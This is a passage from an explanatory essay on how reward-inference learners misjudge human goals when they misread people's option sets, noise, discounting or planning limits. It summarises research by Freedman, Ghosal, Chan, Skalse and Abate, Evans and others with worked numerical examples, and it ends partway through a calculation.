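In all these examples the learner was roughly right about what the person could do, but it can be wrong about that too. Steinhardt and Evans note that if a learner wrongly assumes someone can take an action, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it.

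Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this mistake in detail in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts in it. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

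Although the cheap packet was on the shelf and the person could have picked it up, Freedman and colleagues treat it as missing from the option set because the person was effectively unable to consider it. This fits the earlier definition of an option set, since attention is one of the limits that narrow it.

Formally, the person chooses from a set H, but the learner assumes they chose from a set L. The learner therefore sums over the options in L in the denominator of the softmax formula, when it should sum over those in H. The numerator depends only on the action the person took, so the error is entirely in the denominator. An extra option in L makes the sum larger, and much larger under any goal for which that option would have been excellent, so those goals lose probability. The learner shifts towards goals for which the extra option would have been useless, because it assumes the person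 considered and rejected it.

If the person takes an action outside L, which the learner believed impossible, the learner can tell that it has made a mistake. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default, so they concentrate on cases where the chosen action is in both sets and the learner sees no sign of a mistake.

### Which mistakes do harm?

Freedman and colleagues sort the remaining cases by two criteria. The first is whether the learner leaves out real options, adds imaginary ones, or does both. The second is whether the person could take the option that, among all the real and imaginary ones, best serves their true goal.

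The researchers tested each combination in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid whose squares contain varying amounts of lava. A simulated person starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. The true reward is 2 for reaching the goal, minus penalties for lava and for each step. The learner knows the value of the goal but must infer the weights on lava and time from one route. For each combination, they drew six random pairs of option sets in each world, for a total of 24 trials. The simulated person always took the best route in their own set.

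In each trial, the learner made one inference with the right option set and another with the wrong one. It then acted on each inference, and both results were scored by the true reward. Regret is the first score minus the second, so it is positive when the wrong option set did harm and negative when it helped.

| The learner's mistake | Could the person take the best option? | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
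|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | Tends to be too high | 0.04 |
| Adds imaginary options | Yes | Tends to be too low | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | Tends to be too high | −0.001 |
| Adds imaginary options | No | Tends to be too low | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

(If the learner only leaves options out, its set can't contain a best option that the person lacks, so there is no sixth row.)

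In every row the median regret was zero, so the wrong option set usually didn't change the learner's inference enough to change what it did. The last row stands out because a few trials went very badly. Its worst case had a regret of 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal, while the worst case in the row above was 1.6. With only 24 trials and such a wide spread, the average of 2.059 is very rough. The other averages are rough too, and none of the first three is distinguishable from zero. The evidence that such failures occur is more solid, and Freedman and colleagues can explain them.

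In their illustration, the person has two poor routes to choose from and takes the one with slightly less lava. Suppose the learner assumes that the person could have taken either of these routes or some better ones, including shorter routes with the same amount of lava. It correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but also that they enjoy long journeys. Now suppose the learner overlooks the route that the person rejected, and every other route it considers is shorter and has less lava than the one they took. The person appears to have picked the worst route, so the learner infers the opposite of the truth, that they want as much lava and as long a journey as possible.

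This complete reversal happens only when the learner makes both mistakes at once. If the learner only adds options, its set still contains the ones the person rejected. Those are worse than the chosen option, so they still give the learner at least some correct evidence about the person's goals.

The first two rows of the table are mirror images. Freedman and colleagues prove that this symmetry arises whenever the person would take the same route with either of two option sets. If the person has one set and the learner assumes the other, swapping the sets makes the wrong inference right and the right one wrong, so the regret stays the same size but changes sign. If each pairing is as likely as its swap, the average regret is zero.

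The result is neat but offers little reassurance about the post-it note, because the proof requires the person to choose the same thing from either set. Someone who could memorise a strong password without effort, and who cared about security, would usually do that instead of writing the note.

The researchers acknowledge that random option sets aren't realistic, so they built a fifth grid around a plausible human habit. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where you finish. The best of these routes is long and runs through lava. The learner treats the goal as one source of reward among several, so it also considers a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. That one extra route was enough to produce a regret of 0.666 and a very inaccurate belief about the reward.

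### What this means for the note

In the example of the note, the imaginary best option is memorising a strong password. The learner assumed the person had perfect memory, so it treated this option as one the person had rejected.

The obvious repair is to delete the option. Using the same utilities as before, someone who cares now chooses between the note at −3 and a weak password at −10, and writes the note with probability

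e^(−3) / (e^(−3) + e^(−10)) = 0.999.

Someone who doesn't care is indifferent between the two options and writes the note half the time. The probability that the person cares is therefore 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.500), or 67%. The second learner in the last section, which kept the option and penalized forgetting, got the same answer to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

The two learners agree because forgetting lowered the value of memorising the password so much that hardly anyone would have chosen to do it anyway. If forgetting lowered that value by only 2 on average, memorising and writing a note would be equally good for someone who cares, and the learner that subtracts this loss would give "cares" a probability of just 52%. The learner that deletes the option of memorising would still give it 67%, which is too high.

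A learner that deletes the option of memorising a strong password also cannot explain Bonneau and Schechter's participants, who did memorise strong passwords with enough practice. A learner that instead applies a penalty for forgetting would give this behaviour a low probability. Given that behaviour, though, it would assign a 94% probability to the person caring, since someone who cares has more reason to make the effort. Deleting an option is a reasonable shortcut only when nobody can do it, as with recalling twelve random letters after one glance, rather than when it is merely hard.

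A second mistake about the options would make the original error worse. Suppose the learner also overlooks the weak password, leaving only the strong password and the note. For someone who cares, the note is now the worse of the two, so the learner's probability that the person cares drops from 26% to 19%. The same combination of mistakes caused the disasters in the grids, though the additional error is modest with these numbers.

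Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should err on the side of a large option set, because that makes the complete reversal less likely. In the case of the note, this advice helps only partly, because a large set would keep the weak password on the list but also the strong memorised one, which misled the learner.

A learner can also attribute too much to a person's limits. Suppose the person has a password manager, knows how to use it, and would face the same 1% risk of a break-in with it as with a memorised password. Then their real options are worth −1, −3 and −10 to someone who cares, the same figures that the perfect-memory learner used. That learner's answer of 26% is therefore correct for this person, while a learner that doesn't know about the manager will wrongly arrive at 67%. Freedman and colleagues' simulations don't include a case like this, because their simulated person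 always takes the best option open to them. A learner that sees someone use a program it didn't know about at least notices that something is wrong, but it gets no such warning when the person has the program and ignores it.

### The best available action and the failed one

The note and the trip to the closed cafe both mislead a learner, but only the note gets the person what they wanted. It gives them a strong password they won't lose, which is the best they can do given their memory. The person who went to the cafe wanted a drink and didn't get one.

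The perfect-memory learner correctly valued the note at −3 for someone who cares, as the better-informed learner did, and was wrong only about the alternatives. It therefore inferred that the person didn't much want the extra security that the missing alternative offered. In the cafe example, the learner was right about the alternatives but wrongly valued the trip by what actually happened, rather than by what the person expected when they chose it. So it inferred that they wanted the walk they got.

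To explain the trip to the cafe, the learner has to model the person's beliefs separately from its own and allow that they may be false. Correcting the option set wouldn't help, because the person could have stayed at home. In the case of the note, assuming a false belief would be a mistake, because the writer knows they would forget the password. A learner that assumed some misunderstanding might respond with a lecture about password security.

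An action can fail even if it was a good decision. Someone who wants a drink is sensible to go to a cafe that is open nine times out of ten, and would be right to try it again another day after finding it closed. A learner that has correctly identified a failure still has to work out whether the person made a mistake or was just unlucky.

Some records contain both kinds of action. The forgetful computer user fails by typing three wrong passwords, then takes the best option left by clicking the reset link. Alice is harder to classify. By her own discounted estimates, waiting was the better choice on each of the first eight days. But she ended up with 2.2 (the remaining reward of 3.2 minus the work), when starting at once would have given her 3, and before the eighth day she never planned to wait until the last day.

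## Can the learner treat such actions as random error?

The learner may not need to know about a person's limits, because the softmax model already allows for people sometimes missing the best action. If the person seems to act foolishly, the learner can lower β and infer less from each action. Most work on inferring goals takes roughly this approach. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount that early researchers assumed perfect demonstrators, and that several groups then arrived at the softmax model at about the same time for different reasons.

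The defence works well for accidents. Suppose someone with a perfect memory cares about security, memorises strong passwords for four accounts and, in a hurry, writes the fifth on a note. With the same utilities as before and β = 1, each memorised password multiplies the odds that the person cares by 2.6, while the note multiplies them by 0.36. The learner correctly ends up 95% sure that the person cares.

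The office worker writes the notes on purpose. Under the softmax model, a better action is always at least as likely as a worse one, whatever the value of β. The model therefore can't describe somebody who reliably takes an action that the learner ranks second. For a caring person, the perfect-memory learner ranks memorising the password above writing the note, so it can never give the note a probability above one half. With the example's utilities, that probability never exceeds 37%, but the worker writes the note 99.9% of the time. Lowering β doesn't help much, because it spreads the predicted choices over all the options, including the weak password, whereas the worker almost always makes the same choice.

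### Turning up the noise

Here is the probability of "cares" for both learners from the post-it example at other values of β. Both start at 50%, as before.

| β | Assumes perfect memory: one note | Five notes | Knows about the limit: one note | Five notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.14 | 53% | 63% | 57% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 25% | 66% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.6% | 67% | 97% |
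| 2 | 5% | under 0.001% | 67% | 97% |

The perfect-memory learner does best with β = 0.14, but even then its probability that the person cares reaches only 53% after one note and 63% after five. It rises above 50% only because the note is the second best of three options. At this noise level, someone who cares avoids the weak password more than the note, and so writes notes slightly more often (37%) than someone who chooses at random (33%). When β is above about 0.32, someone who cares chooses memorising so often that they write notes less often than someone who chooses at random, so each note lowers the probability that the person cares.

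The learner could find the value 0.14 by watching people whom it knows to care about security and who have the same poor memory as the office worker. Nearly all of them write notes. If the learner still assumes perfect memory and looks for the β that makes this behaviour most likely, it gets 0.14. Fitting the noise this way raises its answer after five notes from under 1% to 63%. This removes a false certainty, which is a big improvement, but the learner has still learned very little about the person.

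The learner should also notice that the fit is bad. At β = 0.14, someone who cares would memorise a strong password 49% of the time and pick a weak one 14% of the time, and the chance of five notes in a row is only 0.7%. Random errors should be scattered, so if the person deviates in the same way every time, there is probably a reason.

### Fitting the noise to the person

Ghosal and colleagues say that earlier papers tended to leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to pick a fixed value by rule of thumb. They tested whether measuring β would be better.

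The simulated people moved around small grids, with rewards that depended on the colours of the squares, and the learner had 1,000 candidate rewards to choose between. A response could be a demonstration, a choice between two routes, or a decision about when to stop a moving robot. In a calibration phase, the person pursued four rewards that the learner already knew and gave five responses for each. The learner picked the β that made these 20 responses most likely, then tried to infer an unknown reward from five new responses.

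When the simulated people really were softmax choosers, the learner with a fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true value. It did much better than a learner that assumed β = 1 if the people were very noisy. Guessing too high a β was also a good deal worse than guessing too low. If the person takes an action that is worse than the best one by Δ, then the probability of that action under their true goal is at most

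e^(−βΔ),

so a learner with a high β can all but rule out the true goal after a single mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true goal is among those that fit best at any β, and a learner that guessed low is merely less sure of it. In the post-it example the perfect-memory learner thinks that Δ is 2 for someone who cares, which is why its answer falls so fast as β rises. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when in doubt.

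They then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some judged an experience by its most intense moment, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. A fitted β did better than the default for the first two biases but made no difference for optimism. The fitted learner often still did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias.

Treating such actions as random error seems to cause two separate problems. With optimism, the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so calibrating it on known rewards was little help with the next one. With extreme short-sightedness, β was stable and the softmax model fitted the behaviour well, but nearly every candidate reward fitted it equally well, so the learner still couldn't tell what the person wanted.

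Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven real people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of response to ask for, presumably because it had estimated that a person's comparisons were more reliable than their demonstrations. Seven people is a very small sample, but any biases in their responses were real rather than simulated.

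The method needs calibration data, which are hard to get outside a laboratory because somebody has to give the person a goal and trust that they pursue it. An experimenter can do this easily with coloured squares, but it is harder to set how much an employee cares about a break-in. Ghosal and colleagues themselves caution against forcing all human behaviour into the softmax model, particularly where safety is at stake.

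### Deviations as evidence

A learner that treats deviations as noise may also discard some of its best evidence. Contrary to their expectations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that the goals of people who depart from the best action can be easier to infer than those of perfect planners, if the learner knows how they depart from it.

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee. If they always take the better option, they will choose tea every time, whether they like it slightly more or much more. A softmax chooser with β = 1 takes tea 73% of the time if the gap in reward is one unit and 95% if it is three, so an observer can work out the gap from how often they choose tea. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-option problems like this one, an observer learns nothing from perfect choices about which candidate reward is right, but can identify it from the exact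 frequencies of softmax choices.

Systematic deviations can do the same. In one of their grids, there is a large reward on the far side of a hole and a small reward nearby. A perfect planner walks round the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth anything. A learner that knows about the five-step limit can therefore tell from this person's choice whether the small reward has any value, which it could not learn from the perfect planner.

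To test how general this was, Chan and colleagues took the standard equation for planning, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and altered one part at a time. This gave them eight kinds of imperfect planner, including noisy, short-sighted, over-optimistic and loss-averse ones. They built 20 small random worlds, in which a learner with 64 candidate rewards watched up to 30 actions. When the learner had the right model of the planner, every kind except the loss-averse one had at least one setting at which the learner identified the reward better than it did from a perfect planner. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows only that imperfection can help.

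The effect appeared again in a driving simulation. Each driver merged into traffic with the aim of maximising one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they favoured speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if their reward favoured speed enough, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward. The learner began with a 25% probability on each reward. When the reported scores are converted into probabilities, the learner typically gave the true reward 50% after watching a three-step driver, 44% after a five-step driver and still 25% after a seven-step driver.

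In the post-it example, the worker's forgetfulness barely changes how much a learner with the right model can infer from one choice of password. Settling whether the worker cares would take one bit of information. With these invented numbers, the choice provides about 0.3 bits on average, whether the worker's memory is perfect or poor.

Using the wrong model of the person harmed the learner's inferences far more than the person's imperfections themselves did. When the learner assumed softmax noise but the person was biased, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the grid with the hole, a planner who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the nearby reward because the larger one is out of range. The softmax learner wrongly infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one, the same mistake as with the person who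 kept taking the chocolate.

That comparison is a bit unfair to the noise model. Chan and colleagues fixed the learner's β at 10, which assumes people make few mistakes, and Ghosal and colleagues later found that overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. Fitting β would probably have closed some of the gap but, judging by their results with biased people, not all of it.

The learner didn't need to model the limits exactly. In many cases it did better than the softmax learner when it had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better when it modeled one form of short-sightedness as another. This matters because nobody knows precisely how many steps ahead a particular person plans.

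These experiments used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people, they would have no known reward to check the inferences against and couldn't assign anyone a bias. They describe the paper as an analysis, not a practical algorithm.

Chan has since published a rather critical review of an earlier paper from the same line of work, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). That paper is about people who are still finding out what they like. Its main theorem is that a robot that ignores this can keep doing badly no matter how long it has, because it may stop the person from trying what they need to try to learn what they like. In the review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it's important to model how people fall short, but worries that the setting was too simplified to be interesting. Chan adds that it isn't at all obvious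 how to build the insight into working algorithms, and that a simple application to real human data would have made the paper stronger. The review doesn't assess *Human irrationality*, but most of this criticism seems to apply to it too.

### What can the softmax model guarantee?

One might still hope that with enough data the noise model would come right in the end. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when it does. They compare f, the behavioural model that the learner assumes, with g, the way in which the person's behaviour really depends on their reward. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R_h that would produce, under its own model, exactly what the person does:

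f(R_h) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if R_h is guaranteed to be close enough to R*, whatever R* happens to be.

They use two standards of "close enough", both based on policies, which are rules for what to do in each state. The looser standard requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A machine that can carry out the best policy perfectly needs only the looser standard. The stricter one matters if the machine has to choose between policies that all fall short of the best.

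| Behavioural model | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Softmax | If the person takes the best action most often in every state | If the only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If the only error is in its weight α |

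Maximum causal entropy is a relative of softmax in which people get a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping their choices varied. (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for this model.)

The softmax model does well by the looser standard even if the person's errors don't follow the softmax formula or any other, as long as the best action is their most common one and every action has some chance of being chosen. Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could work without the second condition. This supports the noise defence because it covers a great many ways of being imperfect.

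A wrong β is harmless in these theorems because they assume unlimited data from a real softmax chooser. The frequencies of the choices show which actions the person prefers, and a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did a lot of damage, but their learner had only five responses, and with so few, a single slip can look like a strong preference.

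### Small errors in the discount rate

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate γ, the factor by which the person values a reward less for each step they have to wait, or to a wrong transition function T, which describes what happens after each action. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that nothing guarantees a nearly right inferred reward even when the learner's γ and T are nearly right, though they had presumed otherwise in the 2023 paper.

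They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the learner's γ is even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any world where actions make a difference. The same holds for T. They consider 0.5 a very large error.

Suppose, for example, that visiting a certain place brings the person a reward of 960 today and a penalty of 1,000 tomorrow. The learner assumes that the person's daily discount factor, γ, is 0.96, so it values tomorrow's penalty at 960 today and the whole visit at zero. In fact γ is 0.95, which makes the penalty equivalent to 950 today and the visit worth 10. The learner sees the person visit eagerly and, because it calculates that the reward and penalty cancel out, wrongly infers that the person likes the place itself. If the reward and penalty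 were a hundred times larger, the same error of 0.01 in γ would lead the learner to infer a liking worth 1,000.

Few real goals consist of huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel out, and the theorem is about the worst case among all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner which considers a narrower range of reward functions might avoid this result, although it would have to be sure that the range includes the true one. In their 2023 paper, they give the example of a task in which only one step carries any reward. A wrong discount rate does no harm there, because it doesn't affect which policy is best.

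The 2024 paper also proves that small errors in the observed behaviour can mislead the learner. Under softmax and every other model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, two almost opposite rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. Someone with β = 1 who prefers tea by 0.02 units takes it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by the same amount takes tea 49.5% of the time. A learner whose observed frequency is off by one percentage point can confuse the two.

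Neither person minds much which drink they get, so a mix-up would matter little to them. It still counts as close to the largest possible error, because the distance doesn't depend on how strong a person's preferences are.

### Memory and planning limits

The softmax guarantee doesn't apply to the post-it note example. It requires the person to take the best action most often, where "best" is defined by the learner's own model of the world. If the learner assumes people have perfect memory, the best action for a caring person is to memorise the password, which the worker almost never does.

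One can also treat the worker's poor memory as an error in the learner's T. The perfect-memory learner assumes that the worker will still remember on Monday a password memorised on Friday, which is true only half the time. The learner then has no general guarantee, by the theorem on transition functions, and would have none even if it had overestimated the worker's memory only slightly.

The theorems partly cover limits on planning. The discounting results apply directly to someone who is short-sighted because their γ is lower than the learner assumes. They don't apply directly to someone who looks only one choice ahead, but that person also fails the condition for the softmax guarantee, because they take the chocolate where a perfect planner would try the unknown option. Alice fails it because she waits on days when it would be best to work. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a small error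 about hyperbolic discounting, her actual weakness, would be as damaging as a small error in γ.

In all these cases, the theorems show that the learner isn't guaranteed to be right. It may still be right, and the theorems don't show how likely that is. They also cover every possible reward, but the table of noise levels shows that the learner wasn't safe even in the post-it example, which has only two candidate goals.

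### The case for the simple model

People still use the softmax model for good reasons. It has one parameter, and Ghosal and colleagues got a useful estimate of it from 20 responses. The same formula covers demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, so a learner can combine them. A model of limits needs at least one parameter for each limit, and somebody has to decide which limits to include. If a person may or may not have each of four limits, the learner has to work out how 16 versions of that person would plan for every candidate goal.

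A learner with a detailed model of cognitive limits can also infer the wrong limit, as it would if it attributed the student's missed deadline to weak self-control. A learner with a low β mostly stays unsure, which may be better than making a confident mistake.

The softmax model may be enough for narrow tasks, such as Baker and colleagues' maze. It should do well wherever people can take the options the learner has in mind, know roughly what will happen, and usually pick the best one. Choosing a password is also a small, ordinary task, but the first condition doesn't hold for anyone who can't memorise a strong password on the spot.

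## How can a person's limits be built into the learner's model?

Researchers who don't want to treat the office worker's note as an error can write the poor memory into the learner's behavioural model. Most of them follow much the same recipe. They write a program that acts as a person with a given goal and a given limit would act. They leave both the goal and the limit open, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the two together:

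P(goal, limit | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(limit) × P(actions | goal, limit)

The four-row table for the post-it note was a small example of this, with two goals and two kinds of memory. It took a few lines of arithmetic because the worker made one choice at a time. Inference is harder when a person makes a series of choices that depend on each other, because the program then has to plan, and make the kinds of planning mistakes a person would make.

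### Alice and Beth walk to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote programs that model people who have false beliefs and people who discount hyperbolically. One of their examples is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

Their main setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest path, which runs past D2, but goes into D2 instead. (This is a different Alice from the one who put off her task, but she has the same weakness.) Her route makes no sense for someone whose preferences don't change along the way. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, which is closer. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route to the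 cafe that never passes D2.

In the program, both women choose by softmax, and they value an action like this:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here d is how many steps away the action is, U is the utility it brings at that moment, k sets how steeply the person discounts, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. To use the formula, the person has to forecast their own next choice, a′, which Alice and Beth do differently. Alice is naive, meaning that she expects her later self to weigh options as she does now, with all delays counted from the present. Beth, who is sophisticated, sets d to 0 in the forecast, so she predicts what she will want when the time comes to choose. Both of them choose with d = 0 at every step, so only Beth's forecast is right.

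An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the two routes. Let k be 1. A donut is worth 12 on arrival and −6 one step later. A cafe meal is worth nothing on arrival and 19 one step later. (Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant an immediate and a delayed utility, so that the program can represent temptation.)

| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from D2 |
|---|---|---|
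| Donut at D1 | 1.8 (3 steps away) | – |
| Donut at D2 | 1.4 (4 steps away) | 4.0 (1 step away) |
| Cafe by the short route | 2.4 (6 steps away) | 3.8 (3 steps away) |
| Cafe by the long route | 1.9 (8 steps away) | – |

Alice compares the figures in the first column and heads for the cafe by the short route. When she is next to D2, a donut is worth slightly more to her than the cafe, so she goes in. Beth predicts that she would do the same on the short route and end up at D2, which is worth 1.4 to her at the start. The cafe by the long route is worth 1.9 and D1 is worth 1.8, so she takes the long route to the cafe.

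Suppose a learner knows everything here except V, the delayed value of the cafe meal. If Alice is naive and chooses without noise, V must be between 14.4 and 20. With a lower V she would have gone straight to D1, and with a higher one she would have walked past D2. Beth's detour requires a V between 18 and 20, because with a higher V she could have taken the short route and resisted the donut. A donut is worth 6 in total, so the learner concludes that both women prefer the cafe by a wide margin, even though Alice ate a donut. Evans and colleagues also found in their own simulation of Alice's trip that the cafe had to be better than the donut shop, but not so much better that she would have resisted the donut.

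The learner considers that Alice may not discount, may be naive or may be sophisticated. It gives each type a range of utilities, discount rates, noise levels and beliefs, and treats all the possibilities as equally likely at first. From her walk, it infers that she is either naive or very noisy.

To model false beliefs, the program gives the person a probability for each state the world might be in, averages the value of an action over these states, and updates the probabilities when the person sees something new. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. Another explanation for her detour is then that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and went on to the cafe. The learner doesn't have to pick one explanation. It infers a joint distribution over her beliefs and preferences, in which a strong belief that the noodle shop is open goes with a strong liking for noodles.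 If she didn't think the shop was open, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

In three trips, the same person eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the cafe trip. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, and a higher probability if its prior gives less weight to very noisy choices. A learner without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and can only explain the detour as noise, so its predictions about what she will do next are very vague.

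### Do human judges agree?

It's hard to say whether 0.59 is right, because nobody knows what the imaginary diner wants. Evans and colleagues instead compared their learner with human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's and rated several explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. But participants had been primed for these answers, because they knew the diner had accurate information and had already watched two trips that suggested the diner liked the cafe.

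The second experiment dropped this background and asked people to explain the routes in their own words. For both routes, the judges and the learner agreed on the three leading explanations. Temptation did worse this time. Both people and the learner scored it below explanations such as "he didn't know there was a closer donut shop" or a simple liking for one branch over the other. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that the temptation explanation requires, like the gap between 18 and 20 in the example above. Only 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's.

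In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them inferred that the diner preferred the cafe. That is close to the learner's 59%, but also to 50%. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points either way, which includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is wider, at about 14 points. Still, anyone who only counted meals would have chosen donuts, and about half of the people didn't.

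The same approach extends to other limits. Kumar (2016) describes a companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the research. The paper adds people who plan by imagining a limited number of random futures, people who look only a short way ahead, and procrastinators. One short model covers all of these limits. For each, the paper gives a simple everyday scenario in which a learner that assumes optimal behaviour infers the wrong preferences, and shows that the mistakes can become arbitrarily bad.

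These results come from small worlds with a handful of restaurants. But in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that IRL usually can't recover enough of a hyperbolic discounter's reward to identify the best policy for them.

### Plan a little, act, plan again

Looking only a few steps ahead is hard to model because many goals bring no reward until the end. The person who took the chocolate compared two immediate rewards, but someone who must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a gem twenty steps away finds no reward within the next three steps. If the program ignores everything beyond those three steps, the modeled person has no reason to walk in one direction over another.

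Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, have the person aim for a promising point along the way. Their program runs as follows:

1. If the current plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, draw a search budget at random.
2. Search for a plan without looking at more states than the budget allows. States that seem to lie on a cheap route to the goal are exponentially more likely to be explored.
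3. When the budget runs out, adopt the plan that leads to the last state reached, even if it stops well short of the goal.
4. Follow that plan, then return to step 1.

With the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume for the learner, the average budget is about 38 states. A person like this can set off in the wrong direction, notice and turn back, but they can also fail permanently. In one example, a simulated person wants a blue gem behind two locked doors and uses their only key on the first door because that gets them closer, when they should have collected two other keys first. The learner still concludes that they wanted the blue gem.

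To infer the goal, the learner keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a possible plan. After each move the person makes, the learner gives less weight to the guesses that predicted a different move. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it never has to work out what the person would do in situations that don't arise. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, by contrast, solves the whole planning problem for every goal before any actions are observed.

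Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two methods on four puzzles: a taxi picking up a passenger, the maze with keys and gems, lettered blocks to be stacked into a word, and a hacker attacking up to ten servers. They also ran a version of IRL with an unfair advantage: it knew in advance which states the person would visit and could concentrate on those. This table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the actions.

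| Puzzle | Possible goals | Replanning model | Bayesian IRL | IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Hacker | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The replanning model does much better than ordinary IRL in every puzzle except the taxi one, which is tiny. The last column suggests that much of this gap comes from the difficulty of computing plans. Ordinary IRL scored 33% with three gems and 5% with twenty attacks, the same as guessing, because it hadn't finished solving the planning problem. When it had help with planning, it ranked the right goal first more often than the replanning model in all four puzzles.

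The replanning model gave the true goal a much higher probability than the helped IRL learner did, except in the taxi puzzle. In the hacker problem, for instance, the averages were 0.87 and 0.53. The replanning model's errors also look more human. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes through the maze, six of which were inefficient or failed, and said which gem they thought the person was after. Their answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the replanning model's and 0.51 with the helped IRL learner's. When somebody turned back to fetch a second key, people and the replanning model soon revised their guesses about the goal. The IRL learner was slow to do so, because its softmax noise makes it fairly likely that a person will undo a step they have just taken.

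The inefficient routes in the main test came from the same program used in the learner's model, so one would expect the learner to do well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested it on routes from other sources. When the simulated people gave up searching much sooner than in the learner's model, accuracy in the keys-and-gems maze fell from 73% to 53%. On routes from five real people, 30 from each, accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% for block words. The results with real people are encouraging, but five is a tiny sample and the experimenters had designed the puzzles to suit planning.

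However, the learner doesn't infer how persistent a particular person is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the distribution of budgets in advance, and the learner infers only the goal and the plans. The learner can explain why someone turned back, but it can't conclude that they generally plan less than other people.

### How long did the person think?

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, make the amount of thinking one of the unknowns. They assume that each person runs some known algorithm for a number of steps, the budget, and then acts on the best answer so far. The budget may change from one decision to the next, but each person has their own distribution of budgets, which the learner estimates along with the reward:

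P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget), where the sum runs over all budgets.

Their example uses two mazes, each with a blue star and an orange star. In the first, both stars are easy to find, and the person goes to the orange one. In the second, the orange star is just as close, but finding the way there takes more searching, and the person goes to the blue one. Softmax noise can't explain the difference, because it depends only on what each option is worth, and the orange star is worth the same in both mazes.

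Some made-up probabilities show what the budget adds. Say a person goes to the best star they know of 90% of the time, and someone with a small budget never finds the orange star in the second maze. Let both preferences and both budgets start out equally likely. The two choices together then have these probabilities:

- prefers orange, small budget: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
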